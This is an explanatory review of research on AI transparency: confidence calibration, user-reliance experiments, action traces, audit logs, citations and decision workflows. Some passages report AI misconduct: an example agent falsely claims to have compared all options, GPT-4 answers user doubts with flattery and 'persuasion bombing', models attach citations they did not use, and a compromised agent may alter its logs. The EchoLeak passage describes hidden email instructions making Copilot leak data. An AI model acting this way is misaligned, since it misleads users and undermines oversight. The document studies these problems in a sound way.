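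In tests of somewhat older models, calibration varied widely. ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a person with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence each time. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they filled gaps in proofs. GPT-5.2's error was below 0.01 at its highest level of confidence, but most of the other models were badly overconfident at that level, where users are least likely to check.

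### A good average can hide a weak spot

Confidence scores that are perfectly calibrated on average can still mislead a user about one kind of case. Suppose a car-price checker marks 1,000 verdicts as 90% confident. Of these, 900 concern ordinary cars, and 855 of those are right. The other 100 concern vintage cars, and only 45 of those are right. In total, 900 of the 1,000 verdicts are right, so the calibration error is zero. Yet a buyer of a vintage car sees "90%" beside a verdict that has a 45% chance of being right.

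The models in *ConfidenceBench* were unevenly calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the worst calibrated, was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and recalling particular words from books. It was slightly underconfident about questions that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular street kiosk on a given day.

For medical systems, Kelly recommends reporting accuracy and calibration separately for groups defined by age, sex, ethnicity or clinical subtype. This gets harder as the groups get narrower. A hospital may have thousands of patients over 70 but only a handful who also have a rare condition, too few to show whether a reported figure of 90% holds for them.

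### An experiment with five groups

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested whether figures of this kind improve decisions. They asked 272 adults in the United States to guess, from details such as age, education and working hours, whether people in a Californian survey earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant made 10 practice guesses and 40 that counted towards a bonus, and learned after each one whether it was right.

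One group worked without AI. The others saw predictions from a model that was right in 80% of the cases, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement of that accuracy, the model's confidence in each prediction, or its accuracy for similar people alongside its overall accuracy. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second model to group people according to where the first made mistakes.

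The researchers also chose cases so that half of the AI's errors came with a suitably low figure and half with a misleadingly high one. The table shows how the additions affected decisions. An odds figure of 2 means the odds of following the advice were twice those in the group that saw only the prediction, after adjusting for age and practice scores.

| Shown with the prediction | Correct decisions | Odds of following correct advice | Odds of following wrong advice, low figure | Odds of following wrong advice, high figure |
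|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in each case | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People without AI were right 78.0% of the time. Only the groups shown the AI's confidence in each case or its accuracy on similar cases did significantly better, and on average they also did better than the AI alone. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the comparison with it was not fully randomised.

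Stating overall accuracy made people follow the AI more often but barely changed their scores. An overall figure, like the "80%" beside every answer in the earlier example, contains no information about which predictions to doubt. In a loan-prediction task, He and Buijsman likewise found that explaining a system's stated accuracy with analogies did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately. They suspect that participants relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability.

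The groups with case-level figures gained mainly by accepting more correct advice. Overall, they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw only the prediction. They rejected errors more often than those people when the figure was low, but less often when it was high. How much such figures help therefore depends on how often an AI is confidently wrong, which the researchers set in this experiment.

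*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang et al., 2026) presents the experiment as a lesson for physicians. Its abstract concludes that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, whereas showing accuracy on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The original data support the first half better than the second. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scored one point higher than those who saw similar-case accuracy. When the AI was wrong and the figure shown was high, people who saw similar-case accuracy were more likely to follow the error than people who saw no figure. They were less likely to follow it than people who saw the confidence figure, but that difference was not statistically significant. The participants were also members of the public guessing incomes, so the results may not carry over to doctors.

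### When people and the AI fail on the same cases

A low confidence figure improves a decision only if the person can do better than the AI on that case. Suppose an AI marks 300 cases as uncertain and is right on 55% of them. If a person takes over these cases and gets 75% right, the team gains 60 correct decisions. If the person also gets 55% right, the team gains none, however well calibrated the AI's confidence figures are.

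*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which participants were more likely to accept an AI's recommendations when its confidence scores were high. But their decisions did not improve, because they also struggled with the cases on which the AI had low confidence. A low score can still be useful in such cases if the person has another source of help, such as a second test or a specialist.

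More detailed uncertainty figures do not necessarily make people check more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information, while others saw a figure for the whole answer, figures for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

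The shaded words made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays made them less confident in their own answers without raising agreement. Participants who saw figures for each step also did fewer web searches and opened fewer links. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. The displays differed in their graphics and in how the researchers estimated uncertainty, so the level of detail may not be the only cause of these effects. Still, the result for individual steps is a warning to designers, because figures that should prompt people to check seem to have led them to check less.

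### Hedging in words

Chatbots seldom show percentages, so most users can judge a chatbot's doubt only from the wording of its answers, which is a poor guide. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites research showing that language models favour sounding helpful and decisive over expressing uncertainty and use hedging words inconsistently. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes these words as common in models' answers but not reliably matched to the models' internal certainty. People may also read "probably" as a higher or lower chance than the model's figures justify.

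Small differences in how a system phrases its uncertainty can affect how much people rely on its answers. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal mention of uncertainty did.

Poelitz and colleagues tested the effect of well-placed and misplaced hedges. In their puzzle task, a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't normally see which piece the AI chose. The study's 210 participants, all in the United Kingdom, watched recordings of earlier games, in which the AI had chosen correctly 36% of the time. For each move, they said whether they would accept it or step in.

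| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| The message and a precise description of the chosen piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges placed only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

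With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones. A description of the piece helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for, which is the kind of verification Fok recommends. Well-placed hedges helped further, and people who saw these hedges judged the moves about as well as those who could see the board.

However, the researchers could place those hedges only because they knew which moves were wrong. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, 69% of the hedges fell on wrong moves, barely better than chance, since 64% of all the moves were wrong. Hedges on correct moves did the most harm, reducing people's acceptance of those moves from 87% to 49%.

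In separate tests of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the models' stated uncertainty rose, as it should, when the instructions became vaguer. It hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The stated probabilities stayed concentrated on one of the similar pieces, often the wrong one, instead of spreading across them. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification after only 3.5% of instructions and GPT-5 after only 16.7%.

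### Model cards and warnings about limits

A model card can cover things that no single answer reveals. Kelly describes it as a structured label that lists a model's intended uses, the people it is meant for, its known limitations, its performance for different groups and any fairness concerns. A hospital's purchasing team can use the card to reject a model that nobody has tested on children. US regulators have written a version of the card into a rule for health software.

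A general card is less useful to someone making a single decision. A warning that the model does badly on blurred images helps only if the user remembers it and recognises that the current image is blurred.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a warning of this kind on 418 members of the British public. Participants judged an AI's predictions about 15 skin lesions, and those who judged its performance most accurately could earn a bonus. For each lesion, they saw the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score showing how familiar such images were to the model, and a map of the areas that influenced the prediction.

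Beforehand, one group received only basic information about the system. Three other groups also saw two example predictions, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The last group saw one of each and learned about a limitation: slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the AI's output a lot, even though the lesion was the same.

The warning did not make people more suspicious. Participants who learned about the limitation rated their trust in individual predictions at about 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 in the group given basic information. This may be because admitting a weakness makes a developer seem honest, though the study did not test this. The difference may also have little to do with the warning, because these participants had also seen examples, and their trust was not significantly different from that of the group that saw the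 same mix of examples without the warning.

The researchers also compared each person's trust with six measures of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy. The warning and basic-information groups differed significantly on only three of the six. People's trust also did not come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases.

The set of lesions a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introductory information added only about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with particular cases matters more than what people read beforehand. That comparison overstates the role of experience, because the AI's performance differed between the sets. For the trust ratings alone, the figures were about 6% and 5%. The study also asked people about their trust without requiring them to act on the advice,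 so it can't show whether the warning would have changed their decisions.

### Untested failures and changed conditions

Developers can disclose only the limits they know about. Ventura and colleagues could warn people about rotated images because someone had tried rotating them. Otherwise, the card would not have included rotation, and a reader could easily have assumed it caused no problems. Developers can at least show some of the gaps in their testing by listing the groups and conditions it covered.

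Reliability figures can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. In the car example, one in ten of the verdicts marked 90% confident was about a vintage car. If the checker becomes popular with collectors and that share rises to four in ten, the overall accuracy of verdicts marked 90% confident falls from 90% to 75% (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 45%), while the screen still shows "90%".

Kelly warns that medical systems can fail silently in this way as patients, referral patterns and data quality change. Kelly recommends continuing to measure calibration after deployment and treating a significant rise in calibration error as a breach that triggers action. But measuring calibration requires knowing the right answers, which can arrive late. For example, a lender may wait years to learn whether its borrowers repaid.

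In the meantime, a system can check for unfamiliar inputs or rising uncertainty without knowing the right answers. Cabitza and Parimbelli's proposed alerts would flag unfamiliar inputs. Such checks catch some changes but miss others, because a new kind of case may resemble familiar ones. The look-alike puzzle pieces, for example, more than doubled the error rate, while the models' stated uncertainty barely changed.

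## The case for a record people can check: logs, traces and sources

Users have to take a system's rationales and confidence figures on trust. A language model can write a convincing rationale for an answer it reached some other way, and it can put "90%" beside a wrong answer. Some researchers and engineers therefore prefer disclosures that people can check without believing the system's account of itself. For example, a programmer can look at the lines an agent changed in a file, and a reader can find a quoted sentence in its source.

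Software can collect much of this evidence automatically. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to keep detailed records of what they do, which arguably makes their actions easier to follow than a human agent's. A human travel agent, for example, rarely writes down every web page she looks at.

The case for records resembles Fok's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. But a record of actions mostly lets people verify what the agent did, and an agent can carry out every step exactly as recorded and still reach the wrong answer.

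### A trace, step by step

An action trace is a user-visible record of an agent's plan, steps, tool calls and results. Suppose a family of two adults and two children plans to visit a zoo four times in a year and asks an agent whether to buy an annual pass or day tickets. The agent has one tool for fetching web pages and another for arithmetic.

| Step | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | "Annual pass or day tickets? Two adults, two children, four visits" | The user's words, recorded by software |
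| 2. Plan | "Find both prices, then compare them for four visits" | Written by the model |
| 3. Tool call | Fetch page: the zoo's price list | Recorded by software; the model chose the page |
| 4. Result | "Adult €20. Child €12. Family annual pass €240." | The zoo's text, recorded by software |
| 5. Tool call | Calculate: 4 × (2 × 20 + 2 × 12) | Recorded by software; the model chose the sum |
| 6. Result | 256 | The calculator's output, recorded by software |
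| 7. Summary | "I compared all the ticket options on the zoo's website" | Written by the model |
| 8. Final answer | "Buy the annual pass. It saves you €16." | Written by the model |

Software saves all eight lines, but the plan, the summary and the answer show only that the model wrote those words. The tool calls and results show that the agent requested this page and that this text came back.

A sceptical parent can check the recommendation without relying on anything the model wrote. Steps 4 to 6 give the prices and the sum, and €256 is €16 more than €240. If the model had entered three visits instead of four, the parent could see the mistake in step 5.

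The summary in step 7 is false. The trace contains a single page request, so the agent cannot have compared all the options on the website. On a page it never opened, the zoo offers 10% off day tickets bought online. With that discount, four visits would cost €230.40, €9.60 less than the pass. A careful reader can reject the summary's claim by checking the trace, but will not learn about the discount there.

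Other tasks leave other kinds of evidence. For a coding agent, software can compare a file before and after the work and list the changed lines. For an agent that operates a browser, a screenshot shows how the page looked at that moment.

### The user and the developer

During the task, the family mainly needs a warning before any step they cannot undo. Before the agent buys the pass, "€240, non-refundable" is more useful to them than the full price list. They also need a way to stop the agent.

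Many products offered less than this at the end of 2025, when *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces. Five let users watch critical actions live. Users of another five could not easily step in before the agent had finished. The index was based on public information, not tests of the agents' behaviour, so some products may have disclosed more than their documentation suggested.

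Afterwards, the user needs much less. In the zoo example, the two prices, their sum and a link to the price list would be enough. If the agent had bought something or changed a file, the user would also want to know what changed and how to reverse it.

A developer who has to find out why the agent missed the discount needs to know far more, such as whether the page-fetching tool cut off part of the price list or whether a link to the online shop appeared in the text. Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026), in *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, interviewed 13 people at a large technology organisation who had built systems of several cooperating agents and used them in their daily work. One wanted to see, at any point in a run, what information an agent was basing its decision on. This includes the messages agents pass to each other, because one agent's mistake can become the next one's input.

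The builders disagreed about how much of this users should see. One thought it was too early to offer users broad transparency and wanted to serve developers first. Another would give users a high-level summary, and a third wanted step-by-step traces for both users and developers. They also disagreed about the format. One suggested showing the agents' exchanges as a group chat, or as a flow diagram where the work follows a business process. Another objected that agents talking to each other doesn't make a chat window the right display.

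The "catch-22" in the paper's title is about timing. One builder said that transparency matters for long-term trust, but that people considering a new system first want proof that it works. Another observed that "usually people don't care until it is relevant for them", which tends to be when something has gone wrong. By then it may be too late to record the run. All 13 interviewees built these systems and worked for the same organisation, so the interviews are better evidence of how builders think than of what users need.

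### The investigator after an incident

An AI agent, its operator and the providers of the services it used might each blame the others for an incident, so an investigator may need records to establish what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping activity logs (stored records of an agent's inputs and outputs), documentation of the system and information about its tools. The tool information should include details that the agent's log may lack, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it.

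EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025, illustrates the need for records people can check. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public reports did not show whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures may need different repairs. To tell them apart, an investigator would want the email as the system received it, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning text.

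Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, drew on 23 experts to extend the list for security incidents. They would also record every time an agent reads or changes its memory, because an attacker may plant false information there long before it does harm. For each tool call, they would record whose identity and permissions the agent was using. Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. It may show only the position of a click on a web page, when the investigator needs to know that the agent clicked "approve".

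It is also hard to decide how long to keep these records. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when they violated its usage policies. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

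A compromised agent may also alter its own log, so investigators need tamper-resistant storage and, ideally, records from someone other than the agent. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a design that addresses these needs. In one of its examples, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user gets a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user has to show which of the three agents went wrong.

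Under the proposal, the user's system, the agents and the outside services each record their own part, and a shared identifier links the records. Each record of an action includes the time, the agent, the person it acted for, the operation and the permissions in force. The service records each request when it arrives, so its record doesn't depend on what the agent reports. In the zoo example, the web server's record would show that the agent requested only one page.

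For important actions, the records also go into an append-only log, which lets people add entries but not remove them. The log issues a receipt, so nobody can later plausibly deny that the record existed in that form. A separate check, called attestation, can provide evidence of which software was running when the agent acted. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that none of this helps if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude. Their document is an early draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and has no official standing there yet.

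Investigators also have to connect an action to the agent that took it. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) propose agent identifiers, which show people or systems dealing with an AI agent that it is one, and possibly which one. An identifier could also list the agent's developer, user and permissions. If a bank noticed a series of fraudulent transfers by an agent, a regulator could use the identifier to find the company running the agent and ask it to investigate or shut the agent down.

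In Staufer and colleagues' index, only seven of the 30 products published stable identifying details that websites could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. A signature is stronger evidence than a name, which any program can fake, because producing it requires a secret key.

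### Explanations built from the trace

Few users will read a long trace, but a summary in the model's own words brings back the problem the trace was meant to solve. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* by tying every statement in an explanation to a recorded step.

Their method first splits the user's goal into requirements. For the zoo, these might be the day-ticket prices, the price of the pass and the total for four visits. At each step, a language model proposes answers to two questions about each requirement: whether the agent treats it as settled in its next action, and whether the trace contains evidence for it. The method separates evidence in the agent's own text, including what it typed into tools, from evidence that the tools returned.

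Each proposed answer must cite a specific place in the trace. Ordinary software then discards answers that cite something missing or of the wrong kind, and labels each requirement. If the agent had calculated with €240 without having found that price, the label would be "ungrounded". If it had found the price but acted as if it hadn't, the label would be "missed external evidence". Finally, a language model turns the checked report into prose and may not use any other information.

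Vineis and colleagues ran the method on 548 traces of agents answering questions. A human annotator built reference reports directly from 32 of these traces. The method's reports reproduced 82% of the reference on average, compared with 6% when a language model filled in the same template in one go. The scoring counted any discrepancy about a requirement at a given step as an error.

The prose explanations also did better than plain summaries of the trace. Human evaluators rated the overall quality of 97% of the explanations positively, compared with 31% of the summaries, and judged 46% of the summaries unfaithful to the trace. However, one small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, produced all the reports and explanations. A stronger model might summarise traces much better without help.

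The method deliberately does not judge whether the agent's final answer is correct. In the zoo example, it would rate all three requirements as well supported, because the agent did find both prices and add them up. The family would still buy the wrong tickets, even though the explanation was faithful to the trace.

### Citations

A citation also lets readers check a single claim. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds passages that seem relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer and marks which passage supports each statement, so readers can compare the statement with its source.

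*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. The second fault is harder to notice because the link works. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested research reports by 14 language models. The links consistently led to relevant pages, but the models did worst on whether the cited facts were accurate. Accuracy fell when the models searched more deeply, although the links looked as good as before.

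Developers can rule out some errors by having software copy the quotations. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, describes a pattern called Deterministic Quoting, in which quotations come directly from the source document and the model cannot reword them. Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for a Claude feature, promises for similar reasons that every citation points to a real place in the supplied documents. The cited passage may still not support the claim, and some claims may have no citation. Anthropic tells developers who use the feature to extract data to check for missing citations.

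A source can also support a claim without having influenced it. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls a citation faithful only if the document causally influenced the statement. A model may instead answer from what it learned in training and then attach a passage that fits. Researchers can test for this by removing passages from the model's input and measuring how the output changes, one of several approaches that *Cited but Unused* (2026) reviews. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Training models to get answers right did not reduce the rate.

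A reader who only wants to confirm a fact can use any reliable source that states it, but citing a source the model didn't use will mislead a reader who wants to know how the system arrived at its answer. The zoo's price list confirms both prices, but a link to it beside "Buy the annual pass" would make the recommendation look better supported by the page than it is.

### What a record leaves out

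The missed discount shows a general limit of logs. A log can list every page an agent opened, but not the relevant pages it never found or the options it never considered. To notice these omissions, the reader has to know what a thorough search would have included, and people often delegate a task because they don't know that.

Adding detail doesn't fix this, and it makes the record harder to read. Some of Vineis and colleagues' traces, together with the instructions for summarising them, exceeded 250,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which is longer than most novels. Naik and colleagues note that the detail developers need can overwhelm users, while a summary simple enough for users may omit what an auditor is looking for. A system can store the full record and show a short version linked to it, but someone still has to decide what the short version includes.

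Detailed records also expose people's private lives. Even the zoo trace reveals the size of a family and its plans for the year. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over many everyday activities, information about the agents may also be information about their users, which governments or companies could use for surveillance. They suggest collecting less in low-risk settings and giving each party access only to what it needs. Real-time monitoring, in which software checks actions as they happen, can catch some problems without storing a log, but it leaves investigators less to examine later.

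Kühlewind and Birkholz would let the append-only log hold only a hash, a short code computed from the conversation's text that changes if the text is altered. The conversation could stay in protected storage. The log would still show that an interaction took place and roughly when. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, incident reports carry a further risk because an attacker might cause an incident to make the victim disclose confidential information in the report.

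Finally, a record shows what an agent did but doesn't establish why. One builder interviewed by Naik and colleagues wanted to know which information the agents fetched "and why", and how they picked a tool "and why". A log can show what was fetched and how the tool was picked, but its evidence of why is at most the model's own reasoning text, which Ezell and colleagues caution does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can look for causes by rerunning the task with one thing changed, such as removing a suspicious email. They need the same model version, settings and inputs to do this, and an operator that has since updated its model may no longer be able to provide them.

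## The case for changing how people work with AI instead of showing them more

Reasons, reliability figures and records help only if people use them, and people often don't. The students who chose between uninhabited vehicles could see on their display when the aid had ignored rain, yet they rejected hardly any more of its wrong recommendations. Some researchers conclude that extra information does little unless the way of working makes people use it, so they would change the order of the steps, the effort a decision takes, or the division of labour between the person and the AI.

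*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) explains overreliance on AI using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Deliberate thinking takes effort, so people seldom examine each suggestion and its explanation. Instead, they form a general view of how good the AI is and act on that. Even an unexamined explanation can increase overreliance, because people take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

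### Answering before seeing the AI's advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick judgement at the moment of decision, such as a checklist or a pause before a doctor settles on a diagnosis. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these functions with AI advice. In the first, people answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer. This is a two-step workflow; a one-step workflow shows the suggestion immediately. In the second, people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion. In the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button.

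The 199 participants, online workers in the United States, looked at photographs of meals. They had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient, so the on-screen ingredient list omitted it. The table shows how well participants chose what to remove.

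| | No AI | Advice and explanation shown at once | Advice and explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled error recovery, but people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed. The formula for team accuracy suggests that this was because agreement with correct advice fell from about 72% to 67%. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so that five-point drop cancelled most of the 19-point gain in recovery. This kind of forcing is useful mainly where missing an AI error does more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

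The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment provides little evidence about answering first in particular. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) tested that step separately in *Not All Trust is the Same*. They asked 298 online participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict from 15 students' records whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI predicted 11 of the 15 outcomes correctly. Roughly half the participants saw its prediction immediately, and the rest answered before seeing it. About half of each group also saw the three facts that best supported the prediction.

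Answering before seeing the AI's advice increased overreliance. The odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step workflow, and explanations did not significantly change this. Participants' first answers were right 67% of the time, and they changed about 35% of the answers that differed from the AI's. Final accuracy across the whole study was 73%, the same as the AI's. The increase in overreliance surprised Spillner and colleagues, because people who didn't much care about an imaginary task could simply have kept their first answer. They report that participants were more open to the AI's prediction after spending time on a case themselves.

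The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the AI's errors were easier to check in one than in the other. Someone who has already noticed the rice on a plate can see that the AI's list omits it, but someone who has predicted that a student will graduate has no similar way to tell that the AI's answer of "dropout" is wrong, and the disagreement may only make them doubt themselves. This fits Fok's argument that people need to be able to verify an answer.

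Other results are mixed too. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) cites a large study by Green and Chen in which a two-step workflow improved team performance. In a hiring experiment, however, requiring people to answer first did not remove the effect of showing them the AI's reasoning. Breaking a task into more steps also has limits. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow in which people made decisions at intermediate steps, and its success depended heavily on whether they got those decisions right.

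### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that cognitive forcing only delays the recommendation. People may still fixate on it once it arrives, and the explanation still covers only the option the AI prefers. In Miller's alternative, Evaluative AI, the person proposes answers. The system gives evidence for and against each answer the person wants to consider, and need not recommend any.

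Miller's example is a skin lesion with seven possible diagnoses. The system highlights the three most likely. The doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer. The screen lists the lesion's position on the back, its colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for that diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best decisions came from those who formed an early diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Miller intends the method for rare, fairly serious decisions, where people have time to explore.

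Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and an observation x, it is

weight = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose 60% of basal cell carcinomas bleed but only 20% of other lesions do. Bleeding has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1. If 10% of these carcinomas and 20% of other lesions itch, itching has a weight of log 0.5, or about −0.7. If the two signs are independent, the weights add up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds of carcinoma by 1.5. A doctor who sees the weights can discount the weight of a feature that seems irrelevant, such as thick hair over the lesion.

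Le and colleagues had 302 people judge whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers picked the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

| What participants saw | Matched the AI when it was right | Matched the AI when it was wrong | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and the evidence for it | 82% | 74% | 0.29 |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 59% | 54% | 0.30 |
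| Evidence on all three prices, no recommendation | 76% | 53% | 0.27 |

Seeing evidence on every option widened the gap between the first two columns from 8 points to 22, and people took no longer to do the task. But they also followed evidence that favoured the wrong answer. For one expensive house, the evidence favoured "medium", and everyone who saw the evidence on all three prices in a follow-up experiment chose "medium".

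Testing with an AI that is wrong half the time also makes any method that reduces agreement with the AI look better than it would with a more accurate one. If the AI were right more than about three quarters of the time and the percentages in the table stayed the same, evidence on all three prices would produce fewer right answers than a recommendation, because the extra rejections of correct advice would outnumber the errors avoided.

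A second test found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts such as age and education. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. The Evaluative AI group had one button for the evidence in favour and another for the evidence against.

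| Help given | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence, always visible | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evaluative AI | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in score were not statistically significant, so Evaluative AI may have come last by chance. People did take significantly longer with it than with no help or a bare recommendation.

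Participants also made limited use of the evidence. Of the 91 people in the Evaluative AI group, 57 opened it in every round, mostly clicking both buttons within a few seconds. When people in this group later described how they had decided, they mentioned 1.6 facts about the individuals on average, compared with 3.1 among people without AI. Kornowicz suggests that participants with AI may have left part of the thinking to it, which Evaluative AI was supposed to prevent.

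The test conditions were not very favourable to Miller's idea. There were only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, which left little to explore. The participants were also laypeople, whereas Miller has in mind experts choosing among several possibilities. Kornowicz acknowledges both limitations, which are reasons the method might do better elsewhere. However, Le and colleagues also tested laypeople, on a task with just three options, and got a more favourable result.

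### Sending only uncertain cases to a person

Selective routing divides the cases between the person and the AI. Where the AI's confidence is above a set threshold, its answer stands. The person decides the rest. If the AI keeps a share s of the cases and gets a proportion A of them right, and the person gets a proportion H of the others right, then

accuracy = s·A + (1 − s)·H

In the earlier example, the person is right on 75% of the 300 uncertain cases and the AI on 55%. If the person decides those cases and the AI decides another 700 in which it is confident, and is right on 95% of them, together they get 890 of the 1,000 right, compared with 830 for the AI alone. The person can also spend more than three times as long on each case, with 300 to study instead of 1,000.

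With routing, nobody reviews the AI's 35 confident errors. A higher confidence threshold would catch some of them but send the person more cases. Routing also doesn't help if the person struggles with the same cases as the AI, as in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tests three methods based on estimates of how likely the person and the AI each are to be right about a case. Two of them adapt the workflow or the recommendation to those estimates. In one version, as Kornowicz describes it, people saw a recommendation when the AI was likelier to be right and still got the explanation when it wasn't. All three methods reduced excessive trust without causing too little, and team performance improved. But people stayed involved throughout, so this is not evidence for letting an AI settle its confident cases alone. A routing benchmark that researchers derived from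 a study of visual puzzles is not evidence for this either, since it is a calculation and nobody in the study worked that way.

### Checking outside the conversation

People who doubt a chatbot's answer often just ask it to justify itself. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* reports a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who did this while using GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts.

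Consultants who asked GPT-4 for more disclosure in effect got more advocacy. When they questioned a recommendation, the model typically replied with more statistics supporting it. When they pressed further, it offered apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but its conclusion stayed the same. If the questions continued, its replies combined claims of credibility, logical argument and friendly appeals to partnership. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the model produced large amounts of data and analysis that users hadn't requested, which could overwhelm them into overriding their own expert judgement.

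This is a good reason to check an answer outside the conversation that produced it. The model's earlier answer is part of its input when it writes a defence, so the defence is not independent evidence. A consultant can instead recalculate a brand's growth from the company's accounts. The researchers also recommend "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise another system's output. It seems sensible to give a judge only the recommendation and the original data, since the full conversation would expose it to the same persuasive arguments.

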